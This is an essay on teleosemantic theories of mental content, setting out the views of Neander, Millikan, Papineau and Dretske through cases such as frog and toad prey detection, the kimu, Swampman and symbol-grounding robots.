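Her basic notion is the response function. A system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. For example, red things cause a state in the visual system, which we can call RED. If evolution selected the visual system partly for going into this state in response to red, then responding this way is one of its functions, and RED means that something red is there. More generally, a sensory state represents what evolution selected the system to respond to by producing that state.

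This doesn't yet solve the problem of near and distant causes, because light from a red object also causes RED. Neander therefore added a condition about means and ends. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, slightly reworded, a state R of a sensory system S represents C, and not some nearer cause N, if:

1. evolution selected S for producing R in response to C; and
2. if evolution also selected S for producing R in response to N, it did so because responding to N was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

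One of three candidates for the content of the frog's signal is *food*, which fails the first condition because the frog's visual system isn't sensitive to nutritional value. It would respond just as well to a wax fly and wouldn't respond to a real one that sat still. Evolution can select only for dispositions that some ancestors had, and no ancestral frog had eyes that responded to nutrients. Responding to small dark things benefited ancestral frogs because those things were usually nutritious, but on Neander's view this fact is part of the evolutionary background and not part of what the signal means.

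The *pattern of light* on the frog's retina meets the first condition, because the visual system responds to it. But the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the thing that reflects it, not the other way round. The second condition therefore excludes the light and leaves *something small, dark and moving*.

This also deals with the antelope problem, at least for the senses. We don't have to choose among all the benefits that the detector brought, because only what the system responds to can be its content. The response doesn't have to be infallible either, since the visual systems of ancestral frogs could have misfired quite often while evolution was selecting them for it.

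Bacteria may fall outside a theory of perception, but we can still apply the conditions to Dretske's example. The magnetosomes aren't sensitive to oxygen, so their signal isn't about oxygen. But the Earth's magnetism normally produces the local field, and the magnetosomes respond to the Earth's magnetism by responding to that field. The signal would then be about the Earth's magnetic north, and a bacterium that followed a bar magnet would be mistaken after all, about the direction of magnetic north rather than about oxygen.

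The full theory has another part for systems whose states form an ordered range, which Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget explain in their review, *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*. If evolution selected a system for producing internal states whose similarities to one another mirror those among external things, a state can represent something no ancestor ever met, because its place in the range determines its content.

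The reviewers object that a state's place in the range may not be enough to fix its content. They imagine an acceleration-sensing system with five states. Selection has fixed the contents of the two lowest states and the highest, but the two in between never occurred in any ancestor. If the internal range can be stretched or squashed relative to the external one, as Neander allowed, many assignments of accelerations to the two middle states fit the history equally well.

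Other critics question whether a signal can be about only the things that help to cause it. Todd Ganson argues that we see how far away things are partly by using cues that correlate with distance but aren't caused by it. If he is right, Neander's theory can't explain how we see distance. The view that inborn signals are about their causes would also be in trouble, since evolution might well build circuits that exploit useful correlations like these.

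### Ewert's toads

Philosophers often discuss the frog without looking closely at how amphibians catch prey, but Neander relied on research on toads, which hunt in much the same way. Most of it comes from the neuroscientist Jörg-Peter Ewert, who began in the early 1960s by treating the toad's brain as a black box. Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes how he and his colleagues moved flat black shapes around a common toad at constant speed, against a white background, and counted how many times the toad turned towards each shape in a given period, such as a minute.

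The experimenters varied the shapes in three ways. When they lengthened a stripe in its direction of movement, the toad treated it as prey, within limits, but when they lengthened it across its direction of movement, the toad stopped doing so. They also enlarged both dimensions together to make bigger and bigger squares. They called a stripe that moves lengthwise a "worm" and the same stripe moving sideways an "antiworm". The toads made this distinction whichever way the stripe was travelling, so a horizontal stripe was a worm when it moved horizontally and an antiworm when it moved vertically.

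The preference seems to be inborn, at least in the sense that toads don't need any experience of catching prey to have it. Tadpoles, which are vegetarian, don't show it, but it is present once they become land-dwelling toads and sharpens as they mature.

Ewert and his colleagues next looked for brain cells with the same preferences as the whole animal. The cells that carry signals out of the eye didn't have these preferences, but certain cells in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, did. The researchers called these T5.2 cells and recorded from them in toads that were free to move. When a stripe entered a cell's part of the visual field as a worm, the cell's firing rose steeply, and just after the peak the toad turned towards the stripe. When the same stripe came past as an antiworm, the cell fired once or twice and the toad stayed still. Electrically stimulating the layer that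 contains these cells made toads turn or snap as if prey were there.

In the most striking experiment, the researchers recorded from a single T5.2 cell before and after destroying the pretectal thalamus on the same side of the brain. This neighbouring region normally inhibits the tectum. Afterwards the cell responded strongly to antiworms, and the toad hunted them. Ewert, Matsumoto and colleagues also report in *Striato-Pretecto-Tectal Connections* that toads with this kind of damage try excessively to catch any moving object they see and no longer flee from anything.

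Neander took the firing of T5.2 cells to be the state whose content philosophers had been arguing about. Once these cells fire, the toad turns without further processing, and no other cells come as close to recognising prey. They respond selectively to a certain arrangement of visible features, roughly a worm-like thing moving along its length. "Toad food" describes this badly, since the cells fire at a moving strip of card but not at a motionless worm.

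Her case also depends on what the content is supposed to help explain. According to Mendelovici and Bourget, she relied on the principles that a perceptual representation must normally be causally sensitive to what it represents, and that later processing must extract visual content from what the retinas supply. Vision scientists usually assume that the brain represents a thing's visible surface before it represents anything deeper, such as whether the thing is edible. If T5.2 firing meant "food", the toad would represent edibility without first representing a shape. And the natural explanation of what the damage to the pretectum did is that the toad can no longer distinguish lengthwise from sideways movement, not that it can no longer detect calories, which its eyes never could.

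Ewert preferred to call the cells prey detectors, because they respond to worm-like objects "preferably but not exclusively". He defined the prey category by the shapes that make toads hunt, and it includes beetles and woodlice as well as worms. On that definition, detecting prey is just detecting a certain kind of moving shape, so his term gives Neander's opponents less support than it may seem to.

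In *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Frances Egan agrees with Neander that visible features are the best candidate for the content of T5.2 firing, and says that Neander's discussion should settle the matter among teleosemanticists. But she thinks Neander is wrong on a more important question, whether the scientists' explanation of the toad's behaviour supports a theory of content based on functions. The scientists found the cells, worked out what makes them fire and traced what happens next, without needing to know what the cells had evolved to do. If functions play no part in the explanation, its success is no evidence for such a theory.

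Egan also denies that we need evolution to make sense of error. Suppose a scientist interprets a device as an adder, and it goes into the state for 57, then 43, then 99. It has made a mistake, because it should have ended in the state for 100. The standard for error comes from the mathematical function the device computes, whatever its history.

Her first point seems right about how the toad research proceeded, but her second is less convincing. A device that reaches 99 is correctly computing *some* function, and we need a reason to say that it was meant to add. Egan's reason would be that adding explains what the device usually succeeds in doing. But we can't appeal to usual success for a toad whose pretectum was damaged from birth and which has hunted antiworms all its life. To say that this toad is getting something wrong, we have to compare it with other toads, and Neander at least explains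 why they set the standard.

### Sweetness

Suppose the genome builds a circuit that sends a reward signal when something sweet touches the tongue. Sweetness was a good sign of energy in our ancestors' food, which is presumably why the circuit evolved. So the signal could mean either "energy" or "something sweet".

By Neander's conditions, the sweet-taste signal means "something sweet". Sweet receptors respond to molecules that fit them, regardless of how much energy the body will get from digesting those molecules. The tongue doesn't detect calories, just as the frog's eye doesn't detect nutrients, so "energy" fails the first condition. The activity of the receptors themselves is a nearer cause of the signal, but the second condition excludes it because the circuit responds to that activity as a means of responding to what is in the mouth. An artificial sweetener therefore doesn't make the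 signal false, even though it may supply little or no energy.

This result is less secure than the one about the frog. The philosopher Peter Schulte has argued that the means-end condition gives the wrong contents in certain cases, arguably including some in smell, so the chemical senses may be a weak point for the theory. The result also depends on where the circuit ends. If signals from the gut about absorbed energy reached the reward circuit too, the circuit as a whole would be sensitive to energy, and the argument for excluding energy would fail. Physiologists would have to trace the wiring to find out.

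Moreover, Neander's theory covers sensory and perceptual states, and a reward may not be one. The taste signal that reaches the circuit might mean "something sweet" while the reward the circuit then releases means something else, or nothing. Mendelovici and Bourget raise a related doubt about the theory in general. Neander introduced her subject with familiar experiences such as tasting coffee, but nearly all of her argument concerns unconscious brain states that cognitive scientists postulate. She may be right about those states and still not have explained what it is for coffee to taste sweet to someone.

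### Room for error

Early writers on the subject often assumed that the frog's signal had to mean "fly" or "food". They thought that if a frog counted as correct when it snapped at a pellet, misrepresentation would be impossible.

Neander replied that visible-feature content allows for plenty of error, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her examples. A frog's signal would be false if something large and looming set it off. This happens in frogs with damage to the thalamus, which try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. Errors also occur without injury. In some illusions of colour contrast, a person with normal eyesight sees red where nothing is red, so her RED state is false.

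Ewert's toads are arguably another example. A healthy toad hunting a black stripe on a white background snaps at the leading end, where it should snap to catch a worm. Toads shown a white stripe on a black background snapped at the trailing end and usually missed. In both cases they aimed at the place that had just darkened. On Neander's theory, the darkening is plausibly a means of locating the front of the prey, so a toad that snaps behind a white stripe has misrepresented where the front is.

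The objection that error is *impossible* therefore fails, but one can still object that the theory puts errors in the wrong places. If the goslings' signal meant "large moving thing", it was accurate about Lorenz's boots, and the frog's signal was likewise accurate about the pellet. Neander can still say that feeding failed when the frog went hungry and that imprinting failed when the gosling attached itself to the boots, even though both failures followed from accurate signals.

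Whether Neander's theory is satisfying may depend on what you want from the notion of error. When burnt toast sets off a smoke detector, most of us call it a false alarm, because we installed the detector to warn us of fire. An engineer who came to repair it would find nothing wrong, since there was smoke. Neander's theory treats error as the engineer does, which makes sense if you want to know how the toad's visual system works, because it would be odd to look for a fault every time the toad snaps at a piece of card.

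Mendelovici and Bourget think the theory also excludes a more radical kind of error. Perhaps surfaces merely reflect light in certain ways, and this causes us to experience them as having simple colours that they don't really have. If so, healthy colour vision is wrong all the time. On Neander's theory this can't happen, because a healthy visual system's state is about the surfaces that evolution selected the system to respond to. The reviewers suspect she would deny that such cases are possible.

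Toads that people feed by hand are an awkward case for her. Ewert reports that hand-feeding weakens their inborn preference for worm-like shapes, and that the preference returns if researchers disable a part of the forebrain involved in learning. A trained toad may hunt the hand itself. If natural selection alone determines what the toad's signal means, the toad mistakes the hand for a worm-like thing every time the hand brings it a mealworm.

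## The view that it is about what made the response useful

A hand-fed toad that snaps at its keeper's hand gets food, and one might think its signal is right for that reason, whatever Neander's theory implies. Ruth Millikan's theory favours this answer. She starts from what the animal does with the signal and asks what had to be true for that use to help its ancestors.

### Millikan's account

Millikan's model is communication between animals. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers nearby dive for cover. Millikan calls the first beaver the producer of the signal and the others its consumers. Producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. In a frog, the visual system produces the signal, and the motor mechanisms that shoot out the tongue to catch prey are the consumer. On her account, selection or learning must have fitted producer and consumer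 to work together.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the theory, we find the content of a signal roughly like this:

1. Identify the consumer.
2. Ask what earlier consumers of that kind did that led selection to favour them.
3. Ask what the signal had to correspond to, on those occasions, to explain how they managed it. That condition is the content.

A beaver's tail splash means "danger" because diving in response to it helped ancestral beavers when a predator was near and otherwise wasted their energy. Selection favoured the frog's prey-catching system because it fed frogs, and it fed them only when there was food where the tongue landed. The frog's signal therefore means "frog food here, now". It doesn't mean "small dark moving thing", because catching a small dark thing that wasn't food didn't help frogs. It also doesn't mean the light reflected from the prey, since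 light doesn't feed frogs.

Millikan adds that signals belong to sets, and that a rule pairs each member of the set with a condition in the world. The rule for beavers is simple:

splash at place *l* and time *t* → danger at place *l* and time *t*

A honeybee that has found nectar dances for the others, and the length and direction of one part of the dance correspond to the distance and direction of the nectar. Even if no bee has danced for that spot before, her dance has content, because selection favoured the whole rule that matches dances to locations.

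The third step concerns only the occasions when the consumer succeeded in the way that explains why such consumers still exist. Millikan calls this the "Normal" way, with a capital N to show that she doesn't mean the usual way. A signal can therefore be wrong most of the time. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates this with the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which look up when they hear the alarm call that means "eagle", look down at the one that means "snake" and run up trees at the one that means "leopard". Suppose, though Papineau doesn't claim this, that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the eagle calls. A wasted glance does a monkey very little harm, but a missed eagle may kill it. If missing an eagle is a thousand times as bad for the monkey as glancing up, and a glance is enough to escape, then heeding the call is worthwhile whenever the chance of an eagle is above one in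 a thousand. Even if 99 calls in 100 were false alarms, selection would favour monkeys that looked up.

Responding to the call helped monkeys only on the rare occasions when there was an eagle, so those occasions, and not the false alarms, help to explain why monkeys respond to it. Papineau compares this to sperm, which are for fertilising eggs even though nearly all of them die without doing so. Millikan therefore doesn't need Dretske's requirement of certainty. Her theory implies that a smoke detector set off by burnt toast has given a false alarm, as the householder says, contrary to the engineer's view.

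### Papineau's account of desire

Papineau's own theory starts from desires and uses them to explain what beliefs are about. A desire is for the effect that past selection favoured it for producing, whether that selection was among genes or through rewards during learning. Suppose a desire has the function of bringing about E, and it combines with a belief to make someone act. The belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action brings about E. If I want food and a belief leads me to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because that is what would make the trip succeed.

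The formula needs revising because nobody acts on one belief alone. I also have beliefs about where the fridge is and whether I can walk there. Papineau proposes to apply the formula to whole sets of beliefs and then compare sets that share a member. But even if all my beliefs are true, I may still fail for lack of oxygen or some other condition I have no beliefs about.

Other critics have pointed to desires that selection can't have favoured for getting people what they want. John may be the first person ever to want to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia, and a desire for sunny weather can't bring about sunshine. Papineau can reply that people form such desires by recombining concepts that got their content from simpler desires and beliefs. The critics may be right that this reply needs more detail, but inborn drives would be among the simple cases it starts from.

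A more serious problem for drives is that their effects come in chains. Hunger leads to eating, which puts nutrients into the blood, which helps the animal survive and breed. Selection favoured hunger for all of these effects. To pick out one, Papineau borrows from Neander the idea of a *specific* function. If we divide the circulatory system into its parts, the heart's most immediate contribution is pumping. The heart has still performed its function if the lungs fail and the blood carries no oxygen. Similarly, thirst has performed its function once there is water in the body, even if a diseased stomach prevents the water from doing any good.

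This idea also changed Papineau's mind about frogs. He used to think the content of the frog's signal was indeterminate, but now thinks it means "flying insect", because the specific function of the prey-catching system is to catch insects, while other systems swallow and digest them.

Papineau has two replies to the objection that evolution favours useful beliefs and not true ones, each for a different kind of case. In the first, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and happens on a pool halfway there. Its thirst has fulfilled its function, but its belief about the stream hasn't, because the monkey found water only by luck. In the second, a belief is useful because it is false. Perhaps most people overrate their social standing, and this makes them more enterprising. Papineau thinks that such a belief has two functions, as large earlobes might help both with hearing and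 with losing heat. Only the function of guiding action towards whatever the person currently wants fixes the belief's content. Someone who wrongly believes that everyone admires her might enter a popularity contest for the prize money, but the belief won't get her the money.

### Sweet food and sex

A shopper can use a grocery list to decide what to buy or to record what is already in the bag. If the list and the bag don't match, the contents of the bag are wrong in the first case and the list is wrong in the second. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, calls the first use directive and the second descriptive, and proposes that some representations are both at once. An inborn craving seems to be directive. The taste signal that keeps an animal eating something sweet is plausibly both, because it corresponds to something about the food and makes the animal eat more.

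The consumer of the descriptive part is whatever mechanism keeps the animal eating. If selection favoured this mechanism because it brought in energy, then by Millikan's steps the signal means something like "energy-rich food". The signal is then false when an artificial sweetener triggers it, whereas on Neander's theory it is not.

On Papineau's theory, the craving would be for getting sugary food into the body, and absorbing the energy would be the gut's function. A diet drink would not satisfy the craving, even if it made the craving go away. That sounds odd, but Papineau says much the same about the frog, which gains nothing by catching a speck of dirt, even if it is content afterwards.

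Sex is a harder case. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the worry that people may want sex, and not babies or bonding, even though babies and bonding may be what mattered for fitness. Papineau lists sex among the immediate results that a drive can have as its specific purpose. A drive with that purpose need not have failed if conception doesn't follow, just as thirst hasn't failed when digestion is poor. The drive can fully achieve its purpose even when a couple uses contraception.

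This view explains why the sex drive is for sex rather than for babies, but it may not explain why the drive isn't specifically for sex with a fertile partner. Papineau says that the frog's signal is about insects because catching other small black things brought no advantage. Sex with an infertile partner produced no children, so by the same reasoning the drive would be for sex with a fertile partner, and sex with anyone else would leave it unsatisfied. Papineau could say that sex with infertile partners often brought other benefits, such as bonding, but then the drive's content depends on details of human prehistory that nobody knows well.

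### The kimu

The philosopher Paul Pietroski made up a story to show how strange the contents that Millikan's theory assigns can be. The kimu are colour-blind creatures, and their predators, the snorf, hunt in the valley at dawn. A mutation gives one kimu a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red things. Kimu with this mechanism enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. The mutation spreads only because the snorf don't catch them there.

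On Millikan's account, B means something like "no snorf this way", because climbing towards red things helped the kimu only because there were no snorf up there. Nothing in a kimu's brain then represents red. Pietroski found this implausible. Living kimu may never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one in front of them. If you planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly go towards it.

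Millikan accepts the result but replies that what a state represents need not be its cause. If it had to be, she argues, a tortoise couldn't think "chow this way", because nutritiousness is invisible and can't cause anything in the tortoise's eyes. She is right that animals must somehow be able to represent what lies behind appearances to think about food at all, but it doesn't follow that the first visual signal does so.

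Carolyn Price defended Millikan's reading by arguing that we attribute thoughts and desires to make sense of behaviour. Avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. But people do climb hills to watch the sunrise. The reading also makes the kimu at the red flag harder to understand, since it implies that they walk into a crowd of snorf in order to avoid snorf.

Papineau's reply is more convincing. When we picture the kimu enjoying red flowers, we tend to give them eyes like ours, which could also help them find apples or avoid blood. If B guided several kinds of behaviour with different purposes, the condition that made them all succeed might well be the presence of something red, and B would mean "red". But in Pietroski's original story, B does nothing except keep kimu away from snorf, so it is less strange to say that B is about snorf.

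On this view, what an inborn signal is about depends partly on how many uses the animal has for it. If the gosling's parent detector serves only to attach it to a parent, the signal can be about its mother. If the same signal also helped the gosling avoid being trampled by cattle, it would more plausibly be about large moving things. Physiologists could in principle find out which uses the signal has by tracing where it goes.

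The kimu example also illustrates the view's most important consequence, that an inborn signal can be about something no part of the brain can yet recognise. Nothing in a newly hatched gosling can tell a mother from a boot, but its signal may still mean "mother", because mothers made following worthwhile. Turner's argument is therefore no objection to Millikan, since the genes need only build a circuit that responds to a crude cue.

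However, having this content doesn't give the circuit any new abilities. A gosling whose signal meant "large moving thing" would follow the same boots as one whose signal meant "mother", and neither would be any closer to having a concept of its mother. Papineau accepts that we can explain an animal's movements by describing causes inside its head, without mentioning content, but he thinks we need content to explain why the movements succeed. If I believe there are lobsters in a bay, I put my traps there, and if the belief is true, I catch lobsters. Similarly, the cue explains why a gosling follows a boot, while the content "mother" helps explain why following kept earlier goslings alive.

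### Infected flies and nearby crows

A frog benefited from its catch only if many other conditions were met. An infected fly might have made the frog ill, and a nearby crow might have eaten the frog before it could digest the fly. Neander used such cases to argue that on Millikan's theory the frog's signal means "food that is not infected, when no crow is standing by", and so on indefinitely, rather than just "food".

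Millikan replies that the signal could have this content only if the frog's visual system had the function of producing signals that matched such a complicated condition. The light reaching the frog's eye would then have to carry information about infections and crows, and it doesn't. Her reply clearly gives the producer a large role, and she rejects many readers' interpretation of her early work as saying that only the consumer matters to content.

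The reply may also exclude too much from the content. To a frog, the light from a healthy fly looks the same as the light from an infected one, and may look the same as the light from a pellet. If the first similarity excludes "uninfected", it is hard to see why the second doesn't exclude "food", which would leave Neander's "small dark moving thing". Millikan could say that in an ancestral pond this pattern of light made food much more likely, but it also made uninfected food more likely.

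The frog also needed oxygen and gravity, and it would be absurd for its signal to mean that the air contains enough oxygen. Several of Millikan's interpreters have a good answer. They count only conditions that are specific to the signal, meaning that when the signal is absent, the consumer doesn't need these conditions and they don't normally hold. This excludes oxygen, which is always there, but not the light reflected from the fly, which comes and goes with the signal and without which no frog could have caught the fly. Millikan's solution to the problem of near and distant causes may therefore be incomplete.

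These difficulties matter less for the gosling than for the theory in general. Suppose the gosling's signal meant "a healthy mother with no fox nearby". The gosling would still be mistaken when it followed a boot, but it would also be mistaken when it followed its own mother if she was ill.

### Swampman

Millikan, Papineau and Neander all make content depend on past selection, so they face a common objection, usually illustrated with a story Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces him to his elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman moves into Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices a difference. But Swampman has no ancestors, so on the historical account none of his parts has a function, and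 none of his brain states is about anything.

Davidson thought that Swampman meant nothing by the sounds he made, because he had never learned anything. Many people find this incredible. Some of it is easy to accept, since Swampman can't remember a wedding he didn't attend and would be wrong to think that Davidson's house was his. But it is hard to accept that when he sees a bus coming and jumps out of the way, nothing in his head is about the bus.

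One reply is that we are bad judges of such cases, because in real life anything that looks designed has a history of design or selection. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that accidentally assembles a copy of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of the "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. We are inclined to say that the gauge is broken, but nobody made it to measure fuel, so it isn't failing to do anything. Dretske thought we should correct our intuitions about Swampman in the same way. The argument is persuasive about gauges but less so about Swampman if he is conscious. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that looks like a state with content. Dretske denied that Swampman would be conscious, while Neander and Papineau think that a being could be conscious without representing anything.

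Millikan's reply, in *On Swampkinds* (2014), is about what makes things members of one kind. We can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs are copies of earlier frogs and selection keeps weeding out harmful changes. Humans form a kind for the same reason. Swampman and Davidson form a kind because they have the same inner structure, but that doesn't put Swampman in a kind with the rest of us. If people in general salivate, Davidson probably does, and then Swampman does too, but Millikan thinks that only logic connects the first fact with the last, and no science covers both. She writes that if Swampman's brain would make good soup for cannibals, that is as much its function as thinking. He isn't even tall or short, since those words compare someone with his own species.

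A doctor would probably ignore all this and treat Swampman successfully with ordinary human medicine. Millikan can rightly say that this success would rest on a coincidence, but the coincidence would have made Swampman like us in nearly every way that matters to medicine. Her better point is that a theory of what something really is can overrule first impressions. A liquid could look and taste exactly like water without being H₂O, and most philosophers would say it wasn't water. Swampman's states might resemble thoughts in the same superficial way.

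Papineau now prefers to accept that Swampman would have thoughts. His theory concerns what representation is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen and everything that represents has a history of selection. He admits that if a Swampman turned up, the theory would be false. The philosopher Peter Schulte objects that if the theory is supposed to explain what representing consists in, it can't allow even the possibility of a thinking Swampman.

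We could avoid the problem by dropping history. Bence Nanay holds, roughly, that a trait's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes have functions from the moment he appears. Nanay's theory of function has drawn heavy criticism, and Papineau argues that we would gain nothing from a change of this kind. Even if we defined a watch as anything portable that shows the time, whatever its origin, somebody made every actual watch to show the time, and anyone who wants to know how a watch works has to consider what its parts are for. Biologists likewise rely on evolutionary history to work out which effects of an organ matter. This is a reason to be interested in history, but it doesn't show that content depends on it.

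Goslings provide a better reason to keep it. A gosling in Lorenz's care was presumably safest close to him, since he could feed it and keep foxes away. If functions depended only on what would help the animal now, the gosling's signal could well be about Lorenz, and following him would be no mistake. Most people would rather say that the gosling made a mistake and was lucky, like the monkey that found a pool on its way to a dry stream. To say that, we need to refer to the mothers of earlier goslings.

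## The view that content comes only through learning

On Millikan's theory, a gosling's signal can be about its mother before the gosling has learned anything, because of what happened to other goslings long ago. Some philosophers think instead that a creature's states come to be about things only as it learns. Dretske took this view in 1986 to avoid a problem he had found with his example of magnetic bacteria. Two philosophers thinking about robots ruled out inborn meaning more generally.

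### No meanings installed in advance

In 2005, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, reviewed eight answers to Harnad's symbol grounding problem. They judged each answer by what they called the zero semantical commitment condition, which has two parts:

- No innatism: the system may not start out with any meanings already installed.
- No externalism: nobody who already understands the symbols may supply their meanings from outside.

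The system may have sensors, a memory and procedures for learning, as long as these don't involve meanings to begin with. Otherwise the solution assumes what it was supposed to explain. All eight proposed solutions failed, including Harnad's.

To show why Harnad's proposal failed, Taddeo and Floridi imagined a robot with a camera and a neural network that has to form the category "quadruped animal". If people train the network on examples they have already sorted, they have supplied the category. If the network looks for patterns by itself, its built-in biases and feature detectors determine which patterns it finds, and someone still has to check whether those patterns make sense.

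Taddeo and Floridi were equally strict about Kismet, a robotic head at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kismet had built-in "drives", such as one for engagement with its surroundings, and acted to keep them within bounds. A trainer showed it a green object while saying "green", hid the object, and brought it back if Kismet made a similar sound. Taddeo and Floridi objected that the link between word and object came from the trainer, and that Kismet had a rudimentary language module from the start. They thought this was little different from uploading a table of words and meanings.

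Children learn "green" in much the same way, and Taddeo and Floridi don't deny that children succeed. They say we may assume an inborn readiness for language in a human being, but not in a robot whose first meanings we are trying to explain. So their condition doesn't imply that geese have no inborn meanings, but their reasoning seems to apply to geese too. Saying that a gosling hatched with something in its head that is about its mother doesn't explain how that thing could be about her.

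A teleosemanticist can agree that a theory should not merely assume inborn meaning, because teleosemantics tries to explain where that meaning came from. Earlier geese with certain circuits left more descendants, and nobody who already understood the signals had to install the circuits. It is hard to see why we should forbid inborn meaning that a theory explains in this way.

Taddeo and Floridi's own solution also relies on a good deal of inborn machinery. *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* describes a robot made of two machines. The first moves around a laboratory and detects light and dark. An interaction *e* with the room puts it into an internal state S = f(e). The second machine reads that state, but only coarsely, so that a left turn of 32 degrees registers as a left turn. It then takes an unused symbol from its stock, pairs it with the state and stores the pair,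 so the symbol is g(f(e)). Whenever the same state recurs, the machine produces the same symbol.

The coarse reading is hardwired, and Taddeo and Floridi suppose that it evolved, as similar processes did in bacteria. They also suppose that early robots would pair states and symbols haphazardly. Later robots would learn to pair them consistently by strengthening whichever pairings they used most, because their environment would give more energy to robots that learned this way. Taddeo and Floridi regard all of this as non-semantic, like a sunflower's turning towards the sun.

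Taddeo and Floridi may be right that the robots' built-in machinery is just hardware, but then so is a gosling's inborn parent detector, and their zero semantic commitment condition doesn't exclude it. The robots' simulated environment also raises a doubt, because somebody has to decide what earns energy in it. Müller (2015) argued in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* that nothing could satisfy the condition, including Taddeo and Floridi's own solution.

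Taddeo and Floridi's solution also has trouble accounting for error. A symbol first means whatever internal state goes with the robot's action, even if the robot acted at random or did the wrong thing, so the first pairing can't be mistaken. They do speak of "right" pairings later, once the environment has begun to favour some robots over others, but by then they are relying on something very like selected functions.

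### Dretske's dog

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske proposed in 1986 to solve the problem of near and distant causes by requiring that the creature can learn any number of new routes to the same thing. If an animal recognises food only by a fixed set of cues, s₁ to sₙ, its state might just as well have the function of indicating "s₁ or s₂ or … or sₙ", as with the bacteria. But if the animal can always learn another cue, there is no fixed list, and food is the only thing its state has had the function of indicating all along.

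Imagine a dog that gets excited when its dinner is coming. At first only the smell of meat excites it, then the sound of the tin opener does too, and later the theme tune of a programme its owners watch before feeding it. These cues have little in common except that dinner follows them, so one might conclude that the dog's excitement is about dinner.

Barry Loewer pointed out that conditioning stops when the animal dies, so the list of cues that a dog ever learned is then closed. It seems we could say that the dog's state had the function of indicating something on that list. Dretske might have replied that we should include the cues the dog *could* have learned, but Loewer wasn't sure that this would work.

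A simpler reply is to ask why each cue is on the list. The dog learned the tune because dinner followed it, not because the tune belonged with the tin opener in a collection of noises and smells. The list may be finite, but we still need to mention dinner to explain what is on it.

This reply rescues the dog at the expense of Dretske's requirement. If a closed list does no harm to a dead dog, it does no harm to a living frog either. We can ask why frogs respond to small dark moving things, and the answer is that such things were usually food. Evolution could even have added cues to the frog's list over many generations, each because it went with food. What helped was asking why the cues are there, and we can ask that about inborn cues as well as learned ones. (Neander would object that a frog's eye isn't sensitive to food. But a dog's ear isn't sensitive to dinner.)

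Dretske's argument also depends on what makes the dog learn. The dog learns the tune because eating afterwards sets off an inborn reward, which may depend on little more than taste. If its owners gave it something that tasted of meat but contained no nourishment, it might well learn the tune just as fast, at least for a while. So the dog's cues are all followed by a certain taste as well as by food. Learning makes it less plausible that the dog's state is about a tune or a tin opener, but doesn't settle whether it is about food or about the taste. To settle that, we would have to know what the inborn reward is about.

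Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, likewise concluded that Dretske's appeal to learning doesn't allow for misrepresentation. More recently, Justin Garson and Peter Schulte have disagreed about whether a learning mechanism solves the problem of distant causes.

Another objection is that we don't learn all our ways of perceiving. Ewert's toads prefer worm-like shapes even without any experience of catching prey. On Dretske's 1986 view, such a toad would not have misperceived anything if it snapped behind a white stripe, because its visual states wouldn't yet have definite contents. Neither would any other state that an animal's inborn sensory systems produce before it has learned new ways of detecting the same object. That may be tolerable for bacteria, but it is hard to accept for animals with eyes and brains.

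### What explains this animal's behaviour

By 1988, when he published *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement for content, though he still required it for the kind of content that explains what an individual does. In the philosopher Stephen Stich's summary of the account, an inner state C indicates some condition F but at first has nothing to do with any particular movement M. Through conditioning, C comes to cause M *because* C indicates F. Indicating F is now C's function, and C is a belief, or at least a primitive version of one.

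We can explain why the tune makes the dog run to the kitchen by citing what followed the tune in that dog's own life. We can't explain the gosling's behavior this way. Its circuit was ready at hatching to make it follow large moving things, and would have been just as ready if the only such things it was going to meet were boots. If the fact that signals from such circuits indicated mothers helps explain the behavior, it does so through the gosling's ancestors.

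An analogy from the philosopher Elliott Sober casts doubt on whether even the ancestors help. In it, a teacher admits children to her class only if they can already read. Her rule explains why everyone in the class can read, but not why any particular child can, which depends on things like the child's parents or previous school. In the same way, natural selection may explain why nearly all goslings follow their mothers without explaining why any particular gosling does.

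Neander argued against Sober that evolution builds complicated organs in many steps, and each round of selection makes the next step more likely by spreading the variants it builds on. Without the earlier rounds, eyes would almost certainly never have arisen in any animal. Selection therefore helps to explain why you have eyes, as well as why most people do. This seems right for complicated traits, and the circuit behind imprinting is probably complicated enough for the argument to apply.

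If so, what earlier geese's signals indicated helps explain why a gosling follows its mother. But because those signals belonged to other birds, Dretske can still say that the dog's behaviour, unlike the gosling's, depends on what its own state has indicated. This is a real difference between learned and inborn behaviour. His later claim is also easier to accept than his earlier one, because it is compatible with Millikan's theory. A gosling's signal could be about its mother even if this didn't explain why the gosling follows her.

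### An octopus on broken glass

Neither argument shows that content has to come from learning alone. Inheritance and learning might both contribute to it, and Millikan's account of how they could starts from mechanisms whose function is to make new things.

When an octopus settles on the sea floor, its skin changes to roughly match the pattern underneath. Evolution favoured the mechanism that does this because it hid earlier octopuses from predators. In Millikan's terms, making the skin match the background is the mechanism's *direct* function, meaning one that comes from its own history of selection. This function concerns only the relation between the skin and the sea floor, not any particular pattern.

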